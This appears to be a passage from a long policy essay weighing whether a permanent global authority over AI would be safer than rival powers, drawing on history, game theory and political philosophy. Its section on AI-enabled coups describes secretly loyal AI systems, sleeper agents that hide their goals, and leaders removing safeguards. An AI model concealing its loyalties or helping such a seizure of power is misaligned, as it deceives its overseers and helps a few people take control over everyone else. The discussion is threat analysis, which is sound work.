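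Thorstad thinks the evidence for the time of perils is poor, and he examines three reasons people give for believing in it. One is that humanity will become wiser. He replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by enough. Greater unity, for example, might make governments care about the whole world's safety instead of only their own country's. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so acting for everybody would multiply what is at stake for them by 20 at most. (This counts only how much governments would care, and leaves out what a united world could enforce.)

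Another reason is economic. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the worst risks come from technology. He also doubts that governments would spend the optimal amount on safety, because each country would prefer to let others pay and politicians have to think about the next election. The newer paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner treats technological development as a source of risk, which partly answers the first objection. The second still applies wherever the result depends on well-chosen policy.

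The last reason is that humanity will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doesn't think a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to take control of the Earth. The distances between stars might eventually protect people, but humanity won't spread that far for many millennia.

Thorstad mentions a fourth possibility only in a footnote, which is that the development of AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He sets this aside because it depends on questions about AI that are too difficult to settle in one paper. Defenders of a permanent authority have roughly this possibility in mind, so his doubts about the other three reasons don't count against their case. But if the authority were the only thing holding the risk down, dismissing it would bring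 the danger back, whereas people could dismiss it and stay safe if a new vaccine or a wiser public had made the world safe.

### When nobody knows the rate

All these calculations assume a known hazard rate, but nobody knows the real one. Suppose people consider it equally likely that the risk is 20% per century or 0.1%. Surviving 5,000 years would be almost impossible at 20%, while at 0.1% humanity would have a 95% chance. The overall chance of survival is the average of the two, or about 48%. Averaging the risks first, to about 10% per century, would wrongly put it at only 0.5%.

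The same mathematics appears in research on why people and animals prefer earlier rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou, who considered the chance that a promised reward never arrives. If the hazard rate is uncertain, one should weight each possible rate by its probability, and the value of a reward then falls more slowly at long delays than it would at a constant rate.

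Because the risk is uncertain, people can also learn more about it over time. If humanity survives ten centuries without any special protection, the dangerous case looks much less likely, because humanity would have had only an 11% chance of surviving that long in it, compared with 99% in the safe case. Starting from even odds, the probability of the safe case rises to about 90%, and the expected risk for the next century falls from about 10% to about 2%. This is a good reason to review the need for protection from time to time instead of deciding it once. Under a permanent authority, people might learn that the danger had been exaggerated and be unable to act on it.

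However, the evidence is much weaker if an authority has been protecting people all along. Suppose it removes 90% of the risk in both cases. Ten safe centuries are then likely either way, and they raise the probability of the safe case only from 50% to 55%. Reviewers could easily mistake a successful authority for an unnecessary one. They would need other evidence, such as how many serious attacks the authority had stopped.

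Also, nobody could survive to record humanity's extinction, so anyone who checks the historical record will find that humanity has survived. Even at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has that 11% chance of lasting ten centuries, and if it did, its historians would see the same unbroken record as historians in a safe world. A long record of survival may therefore be less reassuring than the 90% suggests, although it isn't obvious how much less.

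### If AI brings the dangers all at once

Measuring risk per century may be misleading if AI speeds up history. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that this would require research effort to grow about 10,000-fold over ten years, after allowing for slow experiments and limited equipment. If the trends they describe continue, AI's total research capability would grow at least ten-billionfold in the decade after it matched that of humans.

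To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

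If a century of progress carries a 20% risk but happens in ten years instead, the annual risk rises from about 0.2% to about 2.2%. The total might stay at 20% if the danger came entirely from the technology. But people and institutions wouldn't speed up by the same amount, so they would make more mistakes. New weapons, AI systems that escape control, and dictatorships that use AI to stay in power could all arrive before governments had learned to deal with any of them.

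Some forecasts are more extreme. The AI Futures Project's 75% example covers only 18 months, which works out to a hazard of almost 8% per month if the danger is spread evenly. The group has also suggested limiting how much existential risk each leading AI company may cause, for example to 1% per month. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1% per month adds up to a risk of about 11% in a year. Over ten years it would be about 70%. Somebody might accept such a limit in a short emergency, but it would be disastrous as a permanent rule.

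This compression makes it more urgent to have some protection ready, but it doesn't clearly strengthen the case for making that protection permanent. If most of the danger comes in a single decade and then passes, an authority that lasts 30 years could provide most of the benefit. But if the decade leaves behind cheap ways to kill billions of people, letting the authority lapse after 30 years could be fatal. People would have to set up the authority before knowing which case they faced.

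MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a decade to force people into a series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Creating a permanent authority would be the hardest to reverse, and people might have only months to think about it. They advise starting to design institutions now, before the rush begins. They also want to prevent any lasting concentration of power, for instance by spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries.

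## The case for: one authority instead of rival powers

Spreading AI across several friendly countries guards against a single tyrant, but their governments could still race one another. People who want a single authority think that rivals will race even when all of them would rather not, and that a treaty would probably fail to stop them.

### Why rivals race when they would rather not

Suppose governments A and B can each either hold back their most dangerous AI projects or race ahead. The numbers in this table are invented, and show how good each outcome is for A, then for B:

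| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

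A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side still gains 1 by breaking it. A penalty would help if it were large and likely enough. For example, if inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be greater than 2. Rivals who face the same choice year after year can sometimes punish each other, but this fails if the winner of the first race becomes too strong for anyone to retaliate against.

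Distrust can cause a race even when neither side wants to win one. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because a reckless race endangers the winner too. Each government would now hold back if it were sure the other would. But with these numbers, it should still race unless it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back. Good inspection alone might solve this milder problem. The case for an authority above the rivals is stronger when a government can gain by cheating, because someone then has to punish cheating.

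### Bostrom's four problems

Bostrom says a singleton could solve some coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent powers. Bostrom lists four that matter for humanity's future:

- **Arms races.** These could end in enormous destruction or extinction, and they are expensive even if there is no war.
- **A race for space.** The economist Robin Hanson has modeled how competing colonists could burn up the resources of the cosmos in their hurry to claim them.
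- **One party's decisive lead.** A state, an elite or even one person might get superintelligence first and use it to harm everyone else or seize most of the world's resources.
- **Harmful evolution.** Competition might favor beings that do nothing but work and copy themselves, until those that enjoy life die out. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

An AI authority would deal directly with arms races in AI and with a decisive lead gained through AI. It would help with the other two only as far as AI drives them. The decisive lead is an awkward case, because whoever gained it might become a singleton. Bostrom answers that a singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly, although he warns that if it turned bad, all of civilization would too.

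### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority to control them. A board of advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had first asked whether inspectors could enforce a ban. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the board concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail as long as countries ran their own atomic industries.

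Nuclear power stations and bombs require much of the same work, so inspectors would have to watch nearly everything. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Inspectors who did no research themselves would fall behind the people trying to fool them. The advisers also thought that a country that suspected another of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

They proposed to give the dangerous work to an international body instead. The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, which would help it recognize cheating. Inspection would be much easier, because any country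 that ran a dangerous plant of its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

According to an official American history, OSTI's *international control*, Baruch made one major change to the advisers' plan by adding enforcement. The advisers had left it out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

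On December 30, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers to explain why. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust the Americans until then. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

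*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) goes further and claims that the plan's authors quietly intended to let both countries continue their atomic projects. If neither side was willing to give up the bomb, better drafting could not have saved the plan. Their rivalry was a strong reason to create an authority, but it also prevented governments from doing so.

### Burnham and Russell

If rivals won't agree to an authority, one of them might impose it. In *The Struggle for the World*, the American writer Burnham (1947) considered a genuine world government a worthy goal but not yet a possible one. According to a hostile review by the socialist Joseph Hansen (1947), Burnham thought an atomic war would annihilate at least one side and might kill everyone, so a single power had to hold all the atomic weapons. In this account, only the United States or the Soviet Union could do this, and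 it had to be the United States because a Soviet monopoly would mean a Communist world empire. However, *The Communist Conspiracy*, a review in Commentary, pointed out that Burnham himself admitted the United States couldn't keep its monopoly for more than a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Bertrand Russell preferred a shared authority but was willing to consider an imposed one. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, written just after the bombing of Hiroshima, Russell (1945) called for an international authority that would control all uranium and have the sole power to make atomic bombs. He feared this was utopian and thought the next best thing would be for the United States to use its temporary lead to make nearly everyone else disarm, even if this took one or two short wars. People have often accused him of wanting to attack the Soviet Union, but Perkins (1994) distinguishes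 an unconditional call for war from Russell's position, which depended on whether the Soviets would accept world government or international control of atomic energy.

By 1961 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and nobody could impose a world government without risking annihilation. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, still thought civilization would not survive for long unless one authority held all the major weapons, since good luck couldn't last forever. He now hoped countries would agree to such an authority voluntarily. To keep its army from splitting along national lines, he proposed mixing nationalities in every large unit and giving the top commands mostly to people from small countries.

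Some people feared that the commander of a world government's army would make himself emperor of the world. Russell replied that every country already runs this risk, and that the leading ones have kept their armies under civilian control. But a coup in one country leaves the others free, and a coup against a world government would not.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

Burnham and Russell thought people would have to choose world government. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, will emerge whether or not anyone intends it. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years.

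Part of Wendt's argument is that states with no higher power to protect them arm themselves out of fear, and their neighbors respond. War becomes more destructive over time, until separate states can no longer keep their people safe. But Wendt doesn't think this is enough to produce a world state, because nuclear deterrence may make a standoff bearable, and states that would all be safer under a common power may not trust each other enough to create one.

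He therefore adds a second force, the desire for recognition. People and nations want others to treat them as equals with rights, and will sometimes die for it. An order that denies them this will face resistance until it breaks down. Even an alliance of all states against aggression would be unstable, because any member could leave and rearm. Only a world state could make recognition an enforceable right.

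On this theory, Burnham's American empire would not have lasted either, because peoples it refused to recognize as equals would have tried to break away. Wendt's world state could stop its members from seceding, but he thinks force alone would provide only temporary security. It would last mainly because its members had little reason to leave. It could also be quite loose, with national armies and no single leader, like a completed European Union on a global scale.

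In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objects that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will. Wendt allows that a plague or an asteroid could interrupt the formation of a world state. Even if Wendt is right, a world state that arrives in 2150 would be too late to prevent an AI race in this decade.

### Would unity end the time of perils?

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) use theories like Wendt's to defend the time of perils hypothesis. They expect a "world system of governance" to emerge, probably within a few centuries. It would make war between states much less likely, settle disputes through an authority its members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation far easier. This system could be a world state, but it could also be a voluntary union of sovereign states or the political scientist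 Daniel Deudney's alternative, in which states restrain one another's most destructive weapons without a central government.

They give three ways in which such a system would reduce the risk of extinction:

1. It would make war between great powers less likely. Terrorists and smaller states are unlikely to use enough weapons to threaten everyone.
2. It would reduce the competition for security that makes great powers reckless even in peacetime. The Soviet biological weapons program could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax.
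3. It would help countries cooperate. It could penalize those that leave the work to others, build trust for risky projects such as deflecting asteroids, and free some of the $2.4 trillion that the world spent on its armed forces in 2023.

Thorstad estimates that unity would multiply a government's incentive to reduce risk by 20 at most. Jebari and Adler reply that unity would work by changing how states deal with each other, not by making leaders care more. The race example supports them, because both governments would still race if every number in the table were multiplied by 20.

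But the example doesn't show how much safer unity would make the world, and Jebari and Adler say this is hard to predict. They claim only that unity would make the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, survivable. They also consider only the risk of extinction, so a lasting tyranny under the new system wouldn't count against it.

Jebari and Adler acknowledge that the system would also have to last, but answer that several theorists expect it to be stable. Wendt thinks a world state would satisfy the desire for recognition. Francis Fukuyama and other liberals think democracies rarely fight each other, so a fully democratic world would stay peaceful. Deudney thinks mutual control of weapons would hold at least while all the world's powers are on Earth.

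These opinions don't add up to one strong case, because the theorists have different systems in mind. Wendt considers anything short of a world state temporary. If he is right, the looser unions that Jebari and Adler also accept would eventually fail. To be confident of stability, one would need to know which theorist is right and whether the world will end up with the kind of system that theorist favors.

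### A single AI developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early proposal for AI, went even further than Baruch's plan in one respect by having a single institution do all advanced development. Everyone else would be banned from training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power, with a suggested limit of 10^24 operations. Member countries would make cloud companies block larger training runs, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

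Without competitors, the consortium could use safer designs even if they were slower or less capable. It would pause if it couldn't prove a system safe, and its members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single secretive laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and they consider using a small network of laboratories instead. They also propose lowering the computing limit as algorithms improve.

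The consortium would unite development but leave enforcement to its members, who would police themselves and check on each other. A powerful member could therefore still defect, which is the problem Baruch wanted to solve by abolishing the veto. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the plan, and they don't discuss how long the consortium would last or whether members could leave.

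### Which benefits need permanence

Most of these benefits come from having one authority, and they last as long as it does. For 20 years, an authority with a 20-year mandate could own the dangerous laboratories, punish cheats and prevent a race just as well as a permanent one. If the danger of one power gaining a decisive lead passed within that time, 20 years would be enough.

Unity requires limits on leaving, since a single powerful deserter could restart the race. In a 1947 article excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Albert Einstein argued for forbidding members of a world government to secede, even though this risked civil war. Members who can't leave individually could still have the right to dissolve the authority together, for example by a three-quarters vote, but a permanent authority would take away that right too.

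A permanent authority would protect against the race that could follow the end of a temporary one. If every government knows that the authority will close in year 20, each will want to be ready to race in year 21. Each will also expect the others to prepare, so the race may begin in secret well before the deadline. A renewable mandate would reduce this problem, but only as long as governments expected to renew it.

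Humanity would need much longer protection from the race for space and from harmful evolution. If the authority lapsed for a few years, a country might launch colony ships that no later authority could catch. Competition would also start favoring harmful traits again whenever the authority stopped counteracting it.

A lapse would be dangerous with ordinary weapons too. Russell quotes scientists who met in Austria in 1958 and thought that, even after complete nuclear disarmament, a major industrial power at war could start accumulating new atomic weapons in less than a year.

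The American advisers of 1946 dealt with this by planning for failure. Barnard and colleagues required that any plan leave countries reasonably secure if it collapsed, and Baruch wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world. Planning for failure would be harder with AI, because a government that seized one laboratory could copy the models there and run them wherever it had enough chips.

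## The case against: a tyranny that no one could end

A faction that seized the authority itself might face no opposition, and the result could be a lasting world tyranny, whereas a government that seized one laboratory would still face the authority's other members.

A tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe even if it eventually ends. In a passage that appears in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord says it is enough if the tyranny lasts until something else destroys humanity, or if it leaves humanity far more likely to collapse than to recover.

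### Kant's "soulless despotism"

The fear of a world tyranny is much older than AI. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (Kant, 1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant admits that separate states live in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them, but he still prefers this to merging them under one power. He argues that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. Despotism can produce peace, he writes, but only by weakening everybody, in "the burial ground of freedom". He hopes for peace based on a balance between lively competitors.

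The American political philosopher John Rawls agreed with Kant two centuries later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Rawls thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions frequently fought for their freedom. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr feared that a world government would need authoritarian methods if its people had too little in common. That is a reasonable worry about any authority that frightened rivals set up in a hurry.

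Hannah Arendt, who wrote a famous study of totalitarianism, called world government "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, quotes her and replies that this objection depends on factual assumptions about politics, so philosophy can't settle it.

At least one of those assumptions may no longer hold. Kant expected a world despotism to lose its grip because it governed too large a territory, and then to collapse into anarchy, which would be terrible but would at least end the despotism. AI that can read every message and patrol every district doesn't get weaker with distance, so it might prevent that collapse and keep the despotism in place.

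Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), finds another reason in Kant's work that would still apply. The ruler of an ordinary state has to compete with other states, and so must leave people enough freedom for industry and commerce to develop. This freedom also helps people educate themselves and discuss politics, which restrains the ruler. The ruler of a world state has no competitors and so loses this reason to preserve freedom. World affairs are also so remote from daily life that few people would stay enthusiastic about debating them.

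Pauline Kleingeld reads Kant more narrowly. She thinks he objected only to creating a world state by force, and her *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses the potential despotism of a state established that way. Fang replies that most states began in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. If Kleingeld is right, Kant's objection would not apply to an authority that every country joined freely, but on Fang's reading, their initial consent would give them little protection later.

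An AI authority would have much narrower powers than the governments these writers feared. Rawls objected to a world government with all the legal powers of a normal central government, but he accepted international organizations that could impose sanctions, or even intervene by force, in grave cases of human rights abuse. His objection applies to an AI authority only if the authority could grow into a government. A permanent one probably could, because it would need enough power to resist every army on Earth.

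### What has ended totalitarian regimes

The best-known modern version of the argument is the economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. It begins with the governments that killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

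The main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended in its thirteenth year. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to relatively normal lives. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

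His answer is that, apart from defeat in war, their great weakness was succession. A regime's founder may be a fanatic, but the next leader may notice that people in freer countries live better and lose faith in the cause. The regime could try to keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. So it has to expose its future leaders to the influences most likely to demoralize them.

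A totalitarian world government could stagnate without losing power, because it would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no richer neighbors to embarrass it. Caplan concludes that the main dangers are political movement toward world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession.

The technologies that worry him include better surveillance, methods of controlling behavior, and medicine that keeps dictators alive for much longer, according to 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that address global problems. Its later article *Stable totalitarianism* adds that a dictator could leave an AI in charge, with orders to pursue the same goals forever, instead of a human heir who might lose faith. Digital error correction could keep the AI's goals from changing.

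The law professor Ilya Somin points out on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that millions have escaped bad governments by emigrating, but people under an oppressive world government would have nowhere to go.

Under an AI authority, countries would presumably keep their own governments, which people could still compare and move between. But people couldn't compare policies on advanced AI, because every country would have to follow the same one. Bostrom concedes a similar point about world government in general. If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow an experiment that revealed a better system.

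### How likely a lasting tyranny is

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never decreases during that time, and rises to 25% if it decreases to one. He admits that these numbers are guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributes to unification.

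Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating a world government. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes his own advice that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". That depends on how serious the other threats are. In the same post, he says that of all the catastrophes in the book, including those involving AI, only nuclear war gives him pause. A reader who thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could accept all his estimates about totalitarianism and still want a world authority.

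80,000 Hours at first thought the risk was much lower than Caplan's 5%, because most long-lasting tyrannies wouldn't be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate only requires a tyranny to last a thousand years. In its later article, 80,000 Hours roughly calculated the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century to be below 1%. This is compatible with Caplan's figure, since a 5% risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century.

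Even a risk this small could matter a great deal. Caplan writes that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". Whether it would be worse is a moral question, which can't be answered by estimating probabilities.

Small risks of tyranny add up over time, just as small risks of extinction do. Somin observes that totalitarian movements have seized power in relatively free societies during crises, as in Germany and Russia. Such a takeover is very unlikely at any given moment, but it becomes more likely over decades or centuries. No such movement has taken over an advanced, long-established democracy, but most people under a world government would never have lived in one. Somin still guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism in a world government's first century or two would be far below 50%.

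Permanence makes this accumulation much worse. Suppose an authority has a 1% chance of being captured each century. If people can overthrow the captors and restore the authority after a century on average, the world will spend about 1% of its time under tyranny. If nobody can overthrow them, the chance that a permanent tyranny has begun is about 10% after 1,000 years and 63% after 10,000.

### Three ways to seize an AI authority

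Dictators have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country once AI systems can replace these people and surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. All three could also work against a world authority that held the most capable AI and could stop everyone else's, like the consortium Hausenloy and colleagues proposed.

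One way is to make the AI systems openly loyal to the person in charge. In Forethought's example, a government buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state but doesn't make clear which comes first, so they sometimes follow illegal orders. An AI authority might start with human inspectors from many countries, who could refuse a director's illegal order or tell their governments about it. If it later replaced them with AI systems that answered to the director, this protection would disappear. Russell wanted to mix nationalities in a world army to stop it from splitting, which can't be done with robots.

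Another way is to give AI systems a secret loyalty. The head of an AI project could order the project's research systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them controlled an army's weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they get a chance to act on them. Forethought warns that secret loyalties could be especially hard to detect if a project is technologically far ahead of the people overseeing it. An authority that bans everybody else's advanced AI would always be far ahead. Outside auditors might have to rely on the authority's own AI systems to check whether those systems were trustworthy.

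The last way is exclusive access. A few officials could use AI that nobody else has to design weapons, plan strategy, win over the public, or hack the robots that armies already use. They might not need to control a large force, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. To prevent this, Forethought recommends sharing the most capable AI among several independent groups and buying military AI from more than one supplier. But a monopoly on advanced AI would rule out much of this sharing. If another AI might help people resist them, the officials could also call it an illegal danger and order its owners to shut it down.

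Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher when only one project is developing the most advanced AI. It advises governments to avoid centralizing development unless they need to in order to reduce other risks, and to make any central project coup-proof. It is fairly optimistic that this can work. Developers can forbid their systems to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, and prevent even senior executives from bypassing security. A world authority could adopt all these safeguards, but Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of them in the course of taking over. In a democracy, the courts, the legislature or a rival company might stop this, but nobody outside a permanent global authority could force it to restore the safeguards.

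An authority that only inspected data centers would be safer. If it had to obey the same limits on AI as everybody else, its officials wouldn't have exclusive access to anything, and outsiders could audit its systems with tools as good as its own. But it would depend on its members' armies to punish serious cheating, and those armies could also close it down, so an authority weak enough to be safe from this kind of coup probably wouldn't be permanent.

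### Does permanence make capture more likely?

Permanence makes an authority more tempting to seize. A dictator with thirty years left to live may not care much whether the authority could last another thousand, but a state, a dynasty or a religious movement might care enormously. Permanence also removes a deterrent, because a single successful takeover would give the plotters lasting control. People who plot to take over a removable authority have to expect the member states to close it or fight back, so they might gain very little even if they succeed at first.

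On the other hand, people seeking to seize power can exploit rules that can be changed. In March 1933, the German parliament used the constitution's own amendment procedure to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The members of a removable AI authority could do something similar in a crisis. A great power could also threaten to block the authority's renewal unless its own candidate became director. If nobody could change or end the authority, its founders could divide power among several branches, each with AI from a different supplier, and later coalitions would have no legal way to undo that division.

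The defenders can draw on Kant, who thought that even "a race of devils" could set up a working state if they were intelligent, by arranging their selfish interests so that each kept the others in check. The branches of an AI authority might check one another in this way, but they might also make a deal, or one might become strong enough to defeat the rest. The authority's permanence, which was meant to protect the founders' safeguards, would then protect the new rulers.

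Permanence helps against outsiders who want to weaken the safeguards, but does much less against insiders who already control the AI. Forethought thinks the biggest risks come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In an authority that develops AI, the project leaders would be insiders. Nobody has measured how much permanence changes either risk. But if insiders are the main danger, permanence probably makes capture more likely overall, and it certainly makes capture harder to reverse.

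Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's 2005 Econlib post, suggested that a world government would be safer in one respect, because a would-be dictator couldn't use a foreign enemy as an excuse to seize extra powers. This is a good point about world government, but it is weaker for an AI authority. Such an authority would exist to find dangerous AI that people might be hiding, so its director could declare an emergency at any time and claim that the evidence had to stay secret.

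### If somebody would rule the world anyway

Defenders of a permanent authority can reply that without it, the world may still end up with a single ruler. Forethought warns that very rapid progress in AI might make one country dominant over all the others. Someone who took over that country in a coup might then be able to control the rest of the world, perhaps indefinitely. Having several AI companies reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. 80,000 Hours adds that a state with a large enough lead might be able to make its rivals give in just by threatening them.

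A ruler who took over the world by force wouldn't have negotiated safeguards with anyone. Kahler made the same argument for a planned world government, which he thought less likely to become totalitarian than an "empire of the stronger" that emerged by itself. Another reader replied that Kahler had no data to show this. That reader also thought officials already ignore written limits on their power, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

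The reply is correct that the risk of capture should be compared with the risk of tyranny without an authority. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state or company will take permanent control of the world by force, and a permanent authority would cut this to 2%. The authority would then reduce the overall risk of tyranny as long as its own chance of capture was below about 8%. Nobody knows any of the real probabilities well enough to do this calculation.

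This comparison supports having an authority more than it supports making it permanent. A removable authority could also stop one country or company from getting too far ahead, for as long as it lasted. But to be able to remove an authority that became a tyranny, states would have to keep enough military power, and perhaps enough advanced AI, to defeat it. One of those states might use the same weapons to take over the world.

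## The case against: a mistake that no one could correct

Even if nobody ever seized a permanent authority, it could do lasting harm if honest founders gave it a flawed mandate and its staff faithfully carried it out. Negotiators would write the mandate in a particular year, probably in a hurry, and later generations would have to live with any mistakes. If the authority relied on AI systems that preserved its mandate exactly, those mistakes wouldn't fade with time.

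### Moral views change

Thoughtful people have often been sure of moral views that almost everyone now rejects. The philosopher William MacAskill points to Aristotle, who was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics but still defended slavery because he thought some people's good lives depended on it. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill concludes that people today are probably making mistakes just as deep. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that humanity might have taken slavery with it if it had settled space a few hundred years ago, segregation if it had done so sixty years ago, and factory farming if it did so today.

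In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from his book, Ord (2020) sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries, but notes that people began to take animal suffering seriously only very recently. If moral views are still improving, a mandate that fixes today's views prevents later improvements.

An AI authority would have to answer moral questions, though it wouldn't need a complete moral code. It would have to decide how many deaths from disease to accept when delaying an AI that might prevent them. It might also have to decide whether AI systems have interests of their own. If they do, a mandate that lets inspectors delete any system at will could be a serious and permanent wrong.

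The founders would also have to decide who gets a say. When Baruch presented his plan for atomic energy in 1946, much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. The United Nations had 55 members at the end of that year and has 193 now. If the founders of an atomic authority had permanently fixed its membership then, most of today's countries would have no seat.

### A definition that ages

Technical mistakes may show up much sooner. Suppose the mandate bans anyone from training an AI system with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The United States used this threshold to define "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). It has since abandoned those rules.

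Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a developer could match a banned system with 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, and with 4.6 × 10^23 after three, which is less than half of 1% of the limit. The gains may slow down, but even if efficiency only doubled each year, the computing required would fall to about a thousandth of its original level in ten years.

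This has already happened to the 10^26 figure, at least in part. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A ban at 10^26 would not have covered them.

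backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One reader replied that the strongest models may well have used more computing, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much the dangerous abilities require. Another thought it meant secret projects would be easier than people had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

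A fixed limit can also become too strict. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and presumably many of them will be harmless by the standards of the time. Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing, says regulators will have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. No single limit will stay right for long, because cheaper computing is a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

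Lawmakers in the European Union expected this. Their AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission must amend that threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such limits only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and combining them with other measures as the technology changes.

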